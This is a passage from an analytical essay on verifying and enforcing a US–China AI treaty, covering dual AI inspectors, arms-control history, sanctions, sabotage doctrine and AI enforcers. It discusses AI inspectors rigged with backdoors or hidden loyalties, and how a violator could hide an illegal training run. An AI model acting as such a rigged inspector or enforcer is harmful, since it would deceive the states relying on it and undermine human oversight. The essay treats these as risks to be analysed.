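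A neutral host, such as a third country, could guard the machine and make it harder for either side to swap the model or tamper with the hardware. But this wouldn't make the model more trustworthy, and the host would be an obvious target for both sides' spies. The Open Skies Treaty used a different arrangement for surveillance flights. As Bucknall and colleagues describe, the observed country could check that the aircraft carried only agreed sensors, or supply its own aircraft. An inspected state could likewise provide the computers while the other state checked them.

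The best starting point seems to be drawing several open models at random and running them on hardware that both states have checked. Neither side would need to share its best technology, and a violator couldn't be sure which model it had to fool. If the open models weren't good enough at inspection, the next thing to try would be a pair of national inspectors.

### What a second inspector adds

Suppose two inspectors each wrongly accuse 2 per cent of compliant sites and miss 10 per cent of violations, and their errors are independent. If an accusation from either inspector is enough, false alarms rise to about 4 per cent, because both inspectors clear a compliant site 0.98 × 0.98 = 96 per cent of the time, while missed violations fall to 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 per cent. If both inspectors must agree on an accusation, false alarms fall to 0.04 per cent, but missed violations rise to 19 per cent.

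The two models' errors are unlikely to be independent. American and Chinese developers train their models on much of the same public text and code, and sometimes on answers from each other's models. If neither model's training data includes a certain way of disguising a training run, both may miss it. Someone might also give both models the same flaw by planting misleading text on public websites.

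The table shows what happens if half of each inspector's errors come from weaknesses that they share.

| Arrangement | False alarms | Missed violations |
|---|---|---|
| One inspector | 2% | 10% |
| Either alarm counts, independent errors | 4% | 1% |
| Either alarm counts, half of errors shared | 3% | 5.3% |
| Both must agree, independent errors | 0.04% | 19% |
| Both must agree, half of errors shared | 1% | 14.7% |

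The overlap in errors removes nearly half of the improvement expected from each rule. Compared with what independent errors would produce, the pair misses five times as many violations when either alarm counts, and raises 25 times as many false alarms when both must agree.

The sabotage experiment suggests that copies of one model miss many of the same faults. Shenoy and colleagues scored auditors on the faults they found, with half credit for a partial diagnosis. One audit by Fable 5.1 scored 37.1 per cent on average, and two audits using different procedures scored 45.5 per cent together. If their errors had been independent, the pair would have scored about 60 per cent. Human auditors' errors were closer to independent, with one auditor scoring 21.9 per cent and two scoring 33.9 per cent together, compared with about 39 per cent if their errors had been independent. An American and a Chinese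 model would probably share fewer errors than two audits by the same model, but nobody has measured this for treaty records.

Whether one alarm should be enough or two should be required depends partly on how rare violations are. If 1 per cent of inspections involve a real violation and errors are independent, about 20 per cent of alarms are genuine when one is enough, compared with 95 per cent when two are required. A treaty could use both rules, with one alarm leading to a closer look and two supporting a formal finding.

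### Whether the checks ever end

Neither side can be certain that the AI inspector hasn't been rigged, because every check on it needs checking too. Someone could have rigged the AI auditor that clears the inspector, or the instruments that engineers use to test its hardware.

The usual reply is that a treaty needs only enough assurance to be better than no treaty. Some checks also need very little trust. For example, two engineers from rival states can each calculate a hash on their own computer and compare the results without having to believe anything the other says.

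The inspecting state has enough assurance if its rival would be worse off cheating than complying. In the earlier example based on Coe and Vaynman's model, a 20 per cent chance of detection in each period was enough to deter cheating. Suppose an honest inspector catches 90 per cent of violations and a rigged one catches none. A state that is 70 per cent sure its tampering still works faces a 0.3 × 0.9 = 27 per cent chance of detection, which is above that threshold. It would have to be more than about 78 per cent sure to gain from cheating.

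The inspecting state only has to make a violator doubt that any backdoor in the AI inspector will work during an inspection, not prove that there is no backdoor. Retraining the model or choosing it at random can create that doubt even if nobody ever finds a backdoor.

The reply is weaker when a single illegal run could give a state a decisive lead, because even a perfect inspector might report the run too late.

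The inspected state will also probably set a higher standard for the sealed machine than its rival sets for the model. If the rival misses a violation, it gets another chance to catch it at the next inspection, but the inspected state can't undo a leak of its weights through a broken seal.

### What human inspectors would still do

People would still have to agree on the questions, choose the samples, guard the room and watch the technicians destroy the memory afterwards. They would also write the made-up records that test the inspector, and change them often enough that neither side could train a model to recognise them.

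Human inspectors could also catch things that AI systems miss. In the sabotage experiment, human auditors fully identified one fault that no AI auditor even partly identified, while the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol found two that every human missed. Treaty inspectors couldn't read the secret records themselves, so they would have to rely on other evidence, such as interviews with staff or a cable that isn't on the building plans. They would also have to search for chips and buildings that the operator left out of its records, because an AI inspector in a sealed room can examine only what someone gives it.

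## What happens after a violation is suspected

Proof of cheating protects the other state only if it arrives before the violation is complete and that state acts on it. A treaty therefore needs a procedure for the days after a violation is suspected, and a penalty that neither government would want to risk.

### How soon detection has to come

Suppose that a treaty's checks together have a 15 per cent chance of catching a secret violation in any month. If the violation takes six months, the chance of finishing it unnoticed is 0.85^6, or about 38 per cent, so the other state has about a 62 per cent chance of catching it before it is finished. If the violation takes two months, the same checks give the other state only about a 28 per cent chance.

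To deter cheating, the chance of being caught times the loss must exceed the chance of escaping times the gain:

P × L > (1 − P) × G

P is the chance that the other state catches the violation in time, L is what the violator then loses, and G is what it gains if it escapes. The loss must be at least 0.38/0.62 (about 0.6) times the gain for the six-month violation, and at least 2.6 times the gain for the two-month violation.

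The faster AI progresses, the less time a violation takes. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty that would halt the most advanced AI development, cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, work that would take a hidden cluster six months now would take the same cluster two months next year and about 20 days the year after.

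| Time the violation takes | Chance of catching it first | Loss needed to deter it, as a multiple of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 86% | 0.2 |
| 6 months | 62% | 0.6 |
| 2 months | 28% | 2.6 |
| 20 days | 10% | 8.7 |

To catch the two-month violation as often as the six-month one, the checks would need a 39 per cent chance of success each month instead of 15 per cent.

A smaller stock of chips gives the other state more time. Halving the chips available for a violation doubles the time it takes, from six months to 12, for example. The same applies to a country that secretly uses the chips it lawfully holds. In the earlier breakout example, a run of 10^27 operations took a month on a million H200s and nearly ten months on 100,000. To deter that run, the violator's loss would have to be 5.7 times its gain with the larger stock and 0.3 times with the smaller one. According to the draft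 agreement, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild if every country scrapped its AI chips and the factories that make them. The agreement would still let countries keep monitored chips.

These figures assume that the other state responds immediately and without fail. If it needs a month to establish the facts and act, it has to catch the six-month violation within five months and the two-month violation within one, and its chances of doing so fall to 56 and 15 per cent. If it instead responds immediately but to only half of the violations it catches, and the violator otherwise keeps the gain, the loss needed to deter the six-month violation rises from 0.6 to 2.2 times the gain. But a violator may spend months collecting chips and building a hidden site before the illegal work starts, which gives the checks more time to detect it.

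### From an alarm to an inspection

An alarm may come from a record-keeping mistake or an inspector's error, so the first step is usually to ask for an explanation. Under the draft agreement, the accused state must acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and answer it within five days. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which served as the model, allows ten days.

If the answer is unsatisfactory, the complaining state can ask for a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspicious site. The accused state must open the site within 24 hours of the governing council's decision. Meanwhile, the complaining state's officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. A day is probably too short to secretly remove 10,000 chips, which would fill 1,250 typical servers, but it's long enough to stop a training run and wipe the records.

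The council must approve each inspection by consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory. The accused state must also approve the inspectors, and no country has to accept more than 20 challenge inspections a year. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a stronger rule, under which a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes to stop it. But by 2025, 28 years after the convention took effect, no member had requested a challenge inspection. An accuser may have to reveal how it learned about a site, and it is embarrassed if the search finds nothing.

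A bilateral treaty could avoid some of these problems by giving each side a fixed number of inspections a year that the other can't refuse. Each side could then inspect routinely, without accusing the other of a violation. The dispute in the nuclear test ban talks over whether to allow three inspections a year or seven suggests that the number would be hard to agree on.

Under the agreement Daley considers, the parties would decide beforehand what counts as a significant breach and what follows from it. Otherwise they would have to negotiate the penalty during a crisis, while the violation continued. They could, for example, respond to a late report with extra monitoring, to missing chips with an immediate inspection, and to an illegal training run with the heaviest penalty.

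### What happened to the INF and New START treaties

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 shows how long a dispute can last when neither side will give way. The treaty banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles under it, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance*.

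American officials began complaining to Russia about a new cruise missile in 2013, and Russia repeatedly denied any violation, as the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* recounts. The United States made the accusation public in July 2014. The same month, Russia claimed that American Mk 41 missile launchers broke the treaty, according to a timeline by NTI (2019), an American non-profit that works on nuclear threats.

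The treaty had its own forum for such disputes, the Special Verification Commission, but the commission had no power to settle them. When it met in November 2016, each side repeated its complaints and they made no progress. The treaty's inspections had ended 15 years earlier, so nobody could resolve the matter by visiting a site.

The evidence also came out slowly. The United States released the missile's Russian name, 9M729, only in late 2017. In November 2018 its director of national intelligence explained how Russia had hidden the violation. Russia had first tested the missile over a long distance from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for some kinds of missile, and then over a short distance from a mobile one. Each test could look legal by itself, but together they helped Russia develop a banned missile. A developer who split an illegal training run into two permitted ones would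 be hiding a violation in much the same way.

In July 2018 America's allies said only that Russia appeared to be violating the treaty, according to a timeline by NATO (2019). They endorsed the American finding that December, when the United States gave Russia 60 days to comply. Talks in Geneva failed in January 2019, and the American withdrawal took effect on 2 August, after six months' notice. Russia had already deployed several battalions with the missile. Sixteen days after leaving, the United States tested a missile of the banned range from a Mk 41 launcher. The Pentagon said the launchers in Europe had a different configuration, but the test gave Russia's counter-accusation some support.

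The dispute lasted six years from the first private complaint to the withdrawal. A violation that took two months would have been complete while the dispute was still in its early stages. Withdrawal was also a weak penalty, because it freed Russia to openly deploy the missile it had been accused of hiding.

New START was the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. The two countries paused its inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic. In August 2022, during its invasion of Ukraine, Russia refused to resume them, arguing that Western travel restrictions gave American inspectors an unfair advantage. It then called off a meeting of the treaty's consultative commission. In January 2023 the United States formally found Russia in violation, and in February Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation but promised to stay within the treaty's limits on weapons.

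The United States responded to Russia's suspension in stages. It stopped sharing data, withheld notices about missile movements and revoked Russian inspectors' visas, while offering to reverse these steps if Russia resumed complying with the treaty. Neither country formally withdrew, but inspections never restarted, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

An AI treaty should treat a suspension of monitoring as seriously as an illegal training run, because the treaty would lose most of its value as soon as monitoring stopped. A state could then claim to be respecting the cap while it trained whatever it liked. Under a nuclear arms treaty, by contrast, satellites could still count missile silos and submarines after the inspectors had left.

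Leaving a treaty at the first sign of cheating can be a mistake. Egel and Vaynman (2021), in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, cite a radar that the Soviet Union built near Krasnoyarsk in violation of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. The United States stayed in the treaty and negotiated new agreements while the dispute continued, and the two sides resolved it in 1989. A treaty can also provide useful information after a violation. Observation flights under the Open Skies Treaty helped the United States track Russian activity in Ukraine in 2014, even though Russia had already violated the treaty.

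In 1986, President Reagan cited Soviet violations when he abandoned the limits in the 1979 SALT II agreement on long-range weapons. Egel and Vaynman are therefore too generous when they also claim that Soviet cheating did not lead to the agreement's collapse. The radar is the better example, but the United States could safely wait because one badly placed radar did not threaten to change the balance of power within months.

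### Matching the violation

The simplest response is to copy the violation. A state that discovers an illegal training run can start one of its own. This threat is credible because the state would probably want to catch up anyway.

But the violator may lose very little from a return to racing. In the first bargaining example, the lagging state got 0.3 of the prize from an agreement and 0.2 from racing, so it would lose only 0.1 if the agreement collapsed. With a 62 per cent chance of detection, that loss deters violations worth up to about 0.17 of the prize. With a 28 per cent chance, it deters only those worth up to 0.04. A violation that could bring a decisive advantage would be worth far more, so the loss would not deter it.

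Matching is also harder for the state with fewer chips. If the leading state has ten times as many, a lagging state that copies its illegal run will need about ten times as long to finish. The threat to match therefore restrains the lagging state more than the leading one.

### Economic penalties and lost chips

Penalties can discourage cheating without ending the treaty. Egel and Vaynman describe the "snapback" sanctions in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which could be restored while the deal stayed in place. If a party complained, the old United Nations sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them off. A veto can usually block sanctions, but here it could only block that vote, so Russia and China could not use one to protect Iran. Britain, France and Germany started the process in August 2025, and the sanctions returned in September.

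The United States and China could agree on tariffs or trade restrictions that return automatically in the same way. Imposing them would hurt much more than imposing sanctions on Iran, because each country depends on trade with the other. In April 2025 American tariffs on Chinese goods reached 145 per cent and Chinese tariffs on American goods reached 125 per cent, but the two governments agreed to cut them sharply about a month later. A violator might therefore reasonably expect to outlast such a penalty.

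The draft agreement would also allow the council to demand that a violator hand over AI hardware. This may be a better penalty, since it imposes a loss and slows down any later violation. Taking half of a state's chips would double the time it needed for its next attempt. But making the violator hand them over would be difficult.

To get around this, the draft mentions, but does not include, three stronger arrangements. American and Chinese officials could install switches that let each country permanently shut down the other's large chip clusters. New chips could require regular approval from several countries to keep working. Or the two countries could put important data centres in third countries, where others could seize them.

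A remote off switch on AI chips would make the penalty immediate, and a violator couldn't negotiate its way out of it. But the switch would also let the other country, or a hacker, shut down a state's AI services during a crisis over Taiwan. It wouldn't stop a hidden cluster, because the violator wouldn't install a switch there. The other state could punish the hidden work only by shutting down chips that weren't involved in it.

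The draft is equally strict about withdrawal. A state must give 12 months' notice and use that time to remove or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. A government that has decided to race would have little reason to comply, so the clause is useful mainly as a warning that others may use force.

### Sabotage and attacks on data centres

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that states will sabotage a rival's AI project if it seems close to superintelligence, without waiting for a treaty, and that fear of sabotage should discourage every state from trying to build it. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The attacks would begin with covert sabotage and escalate to open cyberattacks, then to strikes on data centres, and finally to strikes on targets unrelated to AI.

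MAIM's name recalls the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, but that doctrine relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM relies on the threat of stopping a project before it finishes. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, say that MAIM therefore works even if the victim can't identify the saboteur. In the deterrence condition, sabotage mostly reduces the chance that cheating succeeds, while a tariff increases the loss if cheating fails.

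RAND's Iskander Rehman and colleagues reply that a state loses its project whether it stops voluntarily or is sabotaged, so it may as well continue. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat is useful even against a state that ignores it. The state has to spend money protecting its data centres, which leaves less for research, and early attacks show how seriously its rival takes the matter. This is a good argument for using sabotage to gain time. To deter a determined state, however, a rival would have to threaten more than the project itself, which would greatly increase the danger of war.

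*Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose staff also wrote the draft agreement, casts doubt on whether sabotage could stop a project. Developers who discover that someone has corrupted a training run can go back to the last good copy of the model. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have reached. In exercises, players acting as the American and Chinese governments often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed development but didn't halt it.

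MAIM also needs a red line, an action that both sides know will provoke an attack. Its proponents suggest drawing it at the point where large numbers of AI systems carry out AI research without human help. MIRI thinks this may be too late, because the research could then advance quickly, and too hard for a foreign government to detect. The threat of sabotage is supposed to force a rival to accept inspections, but a state needs something like inspections to know when to make the threat. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that vague lines can deter, noting that no country has shut down the US power grid with a cyberattack even though nobody knows exactly how the US would respond. But a vague line is less useful to a government trying to decide whether a particular data centre has crossed it.

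*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (Jason Ross Arnold, AI Frontiers, 2025) describes how a state could misjudge its rival's AI program. China might collect chips for a national cloud service, and the United States might attack because it thought they were for superintelligence. Or American intelligence might track chips and miss a better algorithm, as it apparently did before the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. If each side expects the other to attack on weak evidence, both have a reason to attack first.

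A treaty could provide much of what MAIM lacks. A cap on chips or training runs is an earlier and clearer red line than automated research, and agreed inspections could show when a state has crossed it. MIRI similarly recommends drawing the line at chip factories or large concentrations of compute. The threat of sabotage could then reinforce the treaty's penalties, though it would be a poor substitute for the treaty.

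Sabotage works only if data centres are easy to damage, though, so the resilience that Frelinger and Mueller recommend would also make it harder to stop a violator. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes that security would have to be strong enough to keep models from terrorists and criminals, yet weak enough for rival governments to watch and disrupt the work. It is hard to meet both requirements.

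Oscar Delaney, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), estimated a chance of about 25 per cent that this kind of deterrence would slow AI by at least six months. He multiplied three estimates: a 70 per cent chance that China would expect American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless, a 60 per cent chance that it would then attack effectively, and a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down. These are one analyst's judgements, but they show how an outcome can be unlikely even when each step towards it is fairly likely.

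The draft agreement would make the use of force lawful between its members. If there is credible evidence that a state is working on superintelligence, other members may take "Protective Actions", including cyberattacks, seizing chips and bombing facilities. Except in emergencies, they must try sanctions and diplomacy first. They must publish their targets and the conditions under which they will stop, and the council reviews each action afterwards. The accused state promises not to retaliate against a proportionate attack or treat it as a provocation.

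That last promise is very hard to believe, because a government that had broken the treaty to build superintelligence would have no reason to keep the part that allowed others to bomb its data centres. The draft's precedents include Stuxnet, the bombing of Iraq in 1998 and the Israeli and American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, all against countries without nuclear weapons. North Korea, which the draft also mentions, left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept its nuclear weapons despite sanctions.

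A covert attack weakens the threat of retaliation that should discourage attacks, even though it might seem safer. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller says that a large missile strike would be obvious, whereas the victim of a cyberattack or a mysterious fire might be unable to prove who was behind it. A false alarm could lead to such an attack on an innocent state, which could then retaliate against the wrong country.

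### Giving AI systems the power to enforce a deal

A more radical idea is to let AI systems enforce the agreement. Inside a country, people can rely on a contract because a court will enforce it, even against someone who later regrets signing. When the American states formed a union, they gave a federal government the power to hold them to it. Rival great powers have never had such an enforcer. To accept one, they would have to trust its officials, who might take sides or change their minds.

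An AI system that controlled weapons, or the off-switches for both countries' chips, might be able to follow the same rules indefinitely. This would directly address the commitment problem. In Powell's condition, the leading state can't credibly promise anything it could later take back by force, and the AI would stop it from taking anything back.

In the first numerical example of the commitment problem, the lagging state could get 3 by confronting its rival immediately, while a permanent 0.4 share of each period's benefit would be worth 4. It would therefore accept an enforceable promise of that share even if it had some doubts about the enforcer. If it expected an enforcement failure to leave it with nothing after the first period, it would need to be only about 72 per cent sure that the enforcer would work.

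To enforce a settlement, AI systems would need to be able to work out its details and respond correctly to unforeseen events. The two governments would have to trust these systems enough to give up real power, and would have to prefer the settlement to whatever they could get by racing or fighting. The enforcer would also have to be stronger than the forces each state kept, or control something neither could quickly replace. Otherwise, a state could ignore a decision it disliked.

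Some supporters of AI enforcement expect trust to develop as armies and economies come to depend on AI. Leaders would already rely on AI systems for important decisions, and those systems would also explain why the deal was worth making. But a leader would have good reason to distrust a system that recommended giving power to AI. Handing nuclear weapons to an AI enforcer would also violate the two governments' pledge to maintain human control, one of the few principles on AI that they share.

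Neither side can yet show that an AI inspector is free of hidden loyalties, and an AI that enforces the treaty would need to meet a much higher standard. A rigged inspector can miss a violation or give a false verdict, but people can still question its findings. A rigged enforcer could disarm one country to benefit the other. The two states could have AI systems jointly train the enforcer and examine each other's work, but those systems would need checking too.

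Even an honest enforcer would make mistakes. At the false-alarm rate in the earlier inspection example, automatic shutdowns would close two of every hundred innocent sites. A more modest version might let the AI system freeze a suspicious site for a few days while people examined the evidence. That would give inspectors time without handing over any weapons, though a state could physically disconnect the freeze mechanism if it was willing to break the treaty openly.

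An AI enforcer strong enough to hold two great powers to a deal might also prevent anyone from changing it, and unlike an empire or a dictator, it might never grow weak or die. The settlement would reflect the balance of power at the time it was made, along with any bad aims of the leaders who made it. If the AI systems served those leaders and not their countries, the leaders could keep themselves in power or divide other countries' resources between them.

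The two states could give the deal an expiry date, but the commitment problem would return as that date approached. A lagging state that expected to lose its protection when the deal expired might confront its rival before then. Allowing changes by mutual consent would be safer, since neither side could remove the other's protection alone. But requiring mutual consent wouldn't help people in other countries, or citizens whose own government had agreed to something they opposed.

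AI that can enforce a treaty may arrive at about the same time as, or later than, AI that can give one state a decisive advantage. A state that expected to win soon would have less reason to submit to an enforcer, and its rival would have more reason to attack while it still could. Katzke and Futerman argue that the rival might expect a cyberattack or conventional strike on data centres to stay limited, and so be more willing to risk one. Fear of war could also push both sides to negotiate, but nobody knows whether war or negotiation would come first.

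Better commitments can even cause conflict. DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* considers AI systems that can bind themselves to a bargaining position in ways that people can't. If one commits to taking at least 50 per cent of a resource and the other to taking 70 per cent, they can't both succeed, and each carries out whatever it threatened to do if talks failed. This can happen even when both keep their word and neither hides information. More flexible commitments could avoid some of these clashes, for example by letting a system change its demand once it learns what the other has committed to. But if a rival knows that a system is flexible, it has a reason to commit first and demand more.
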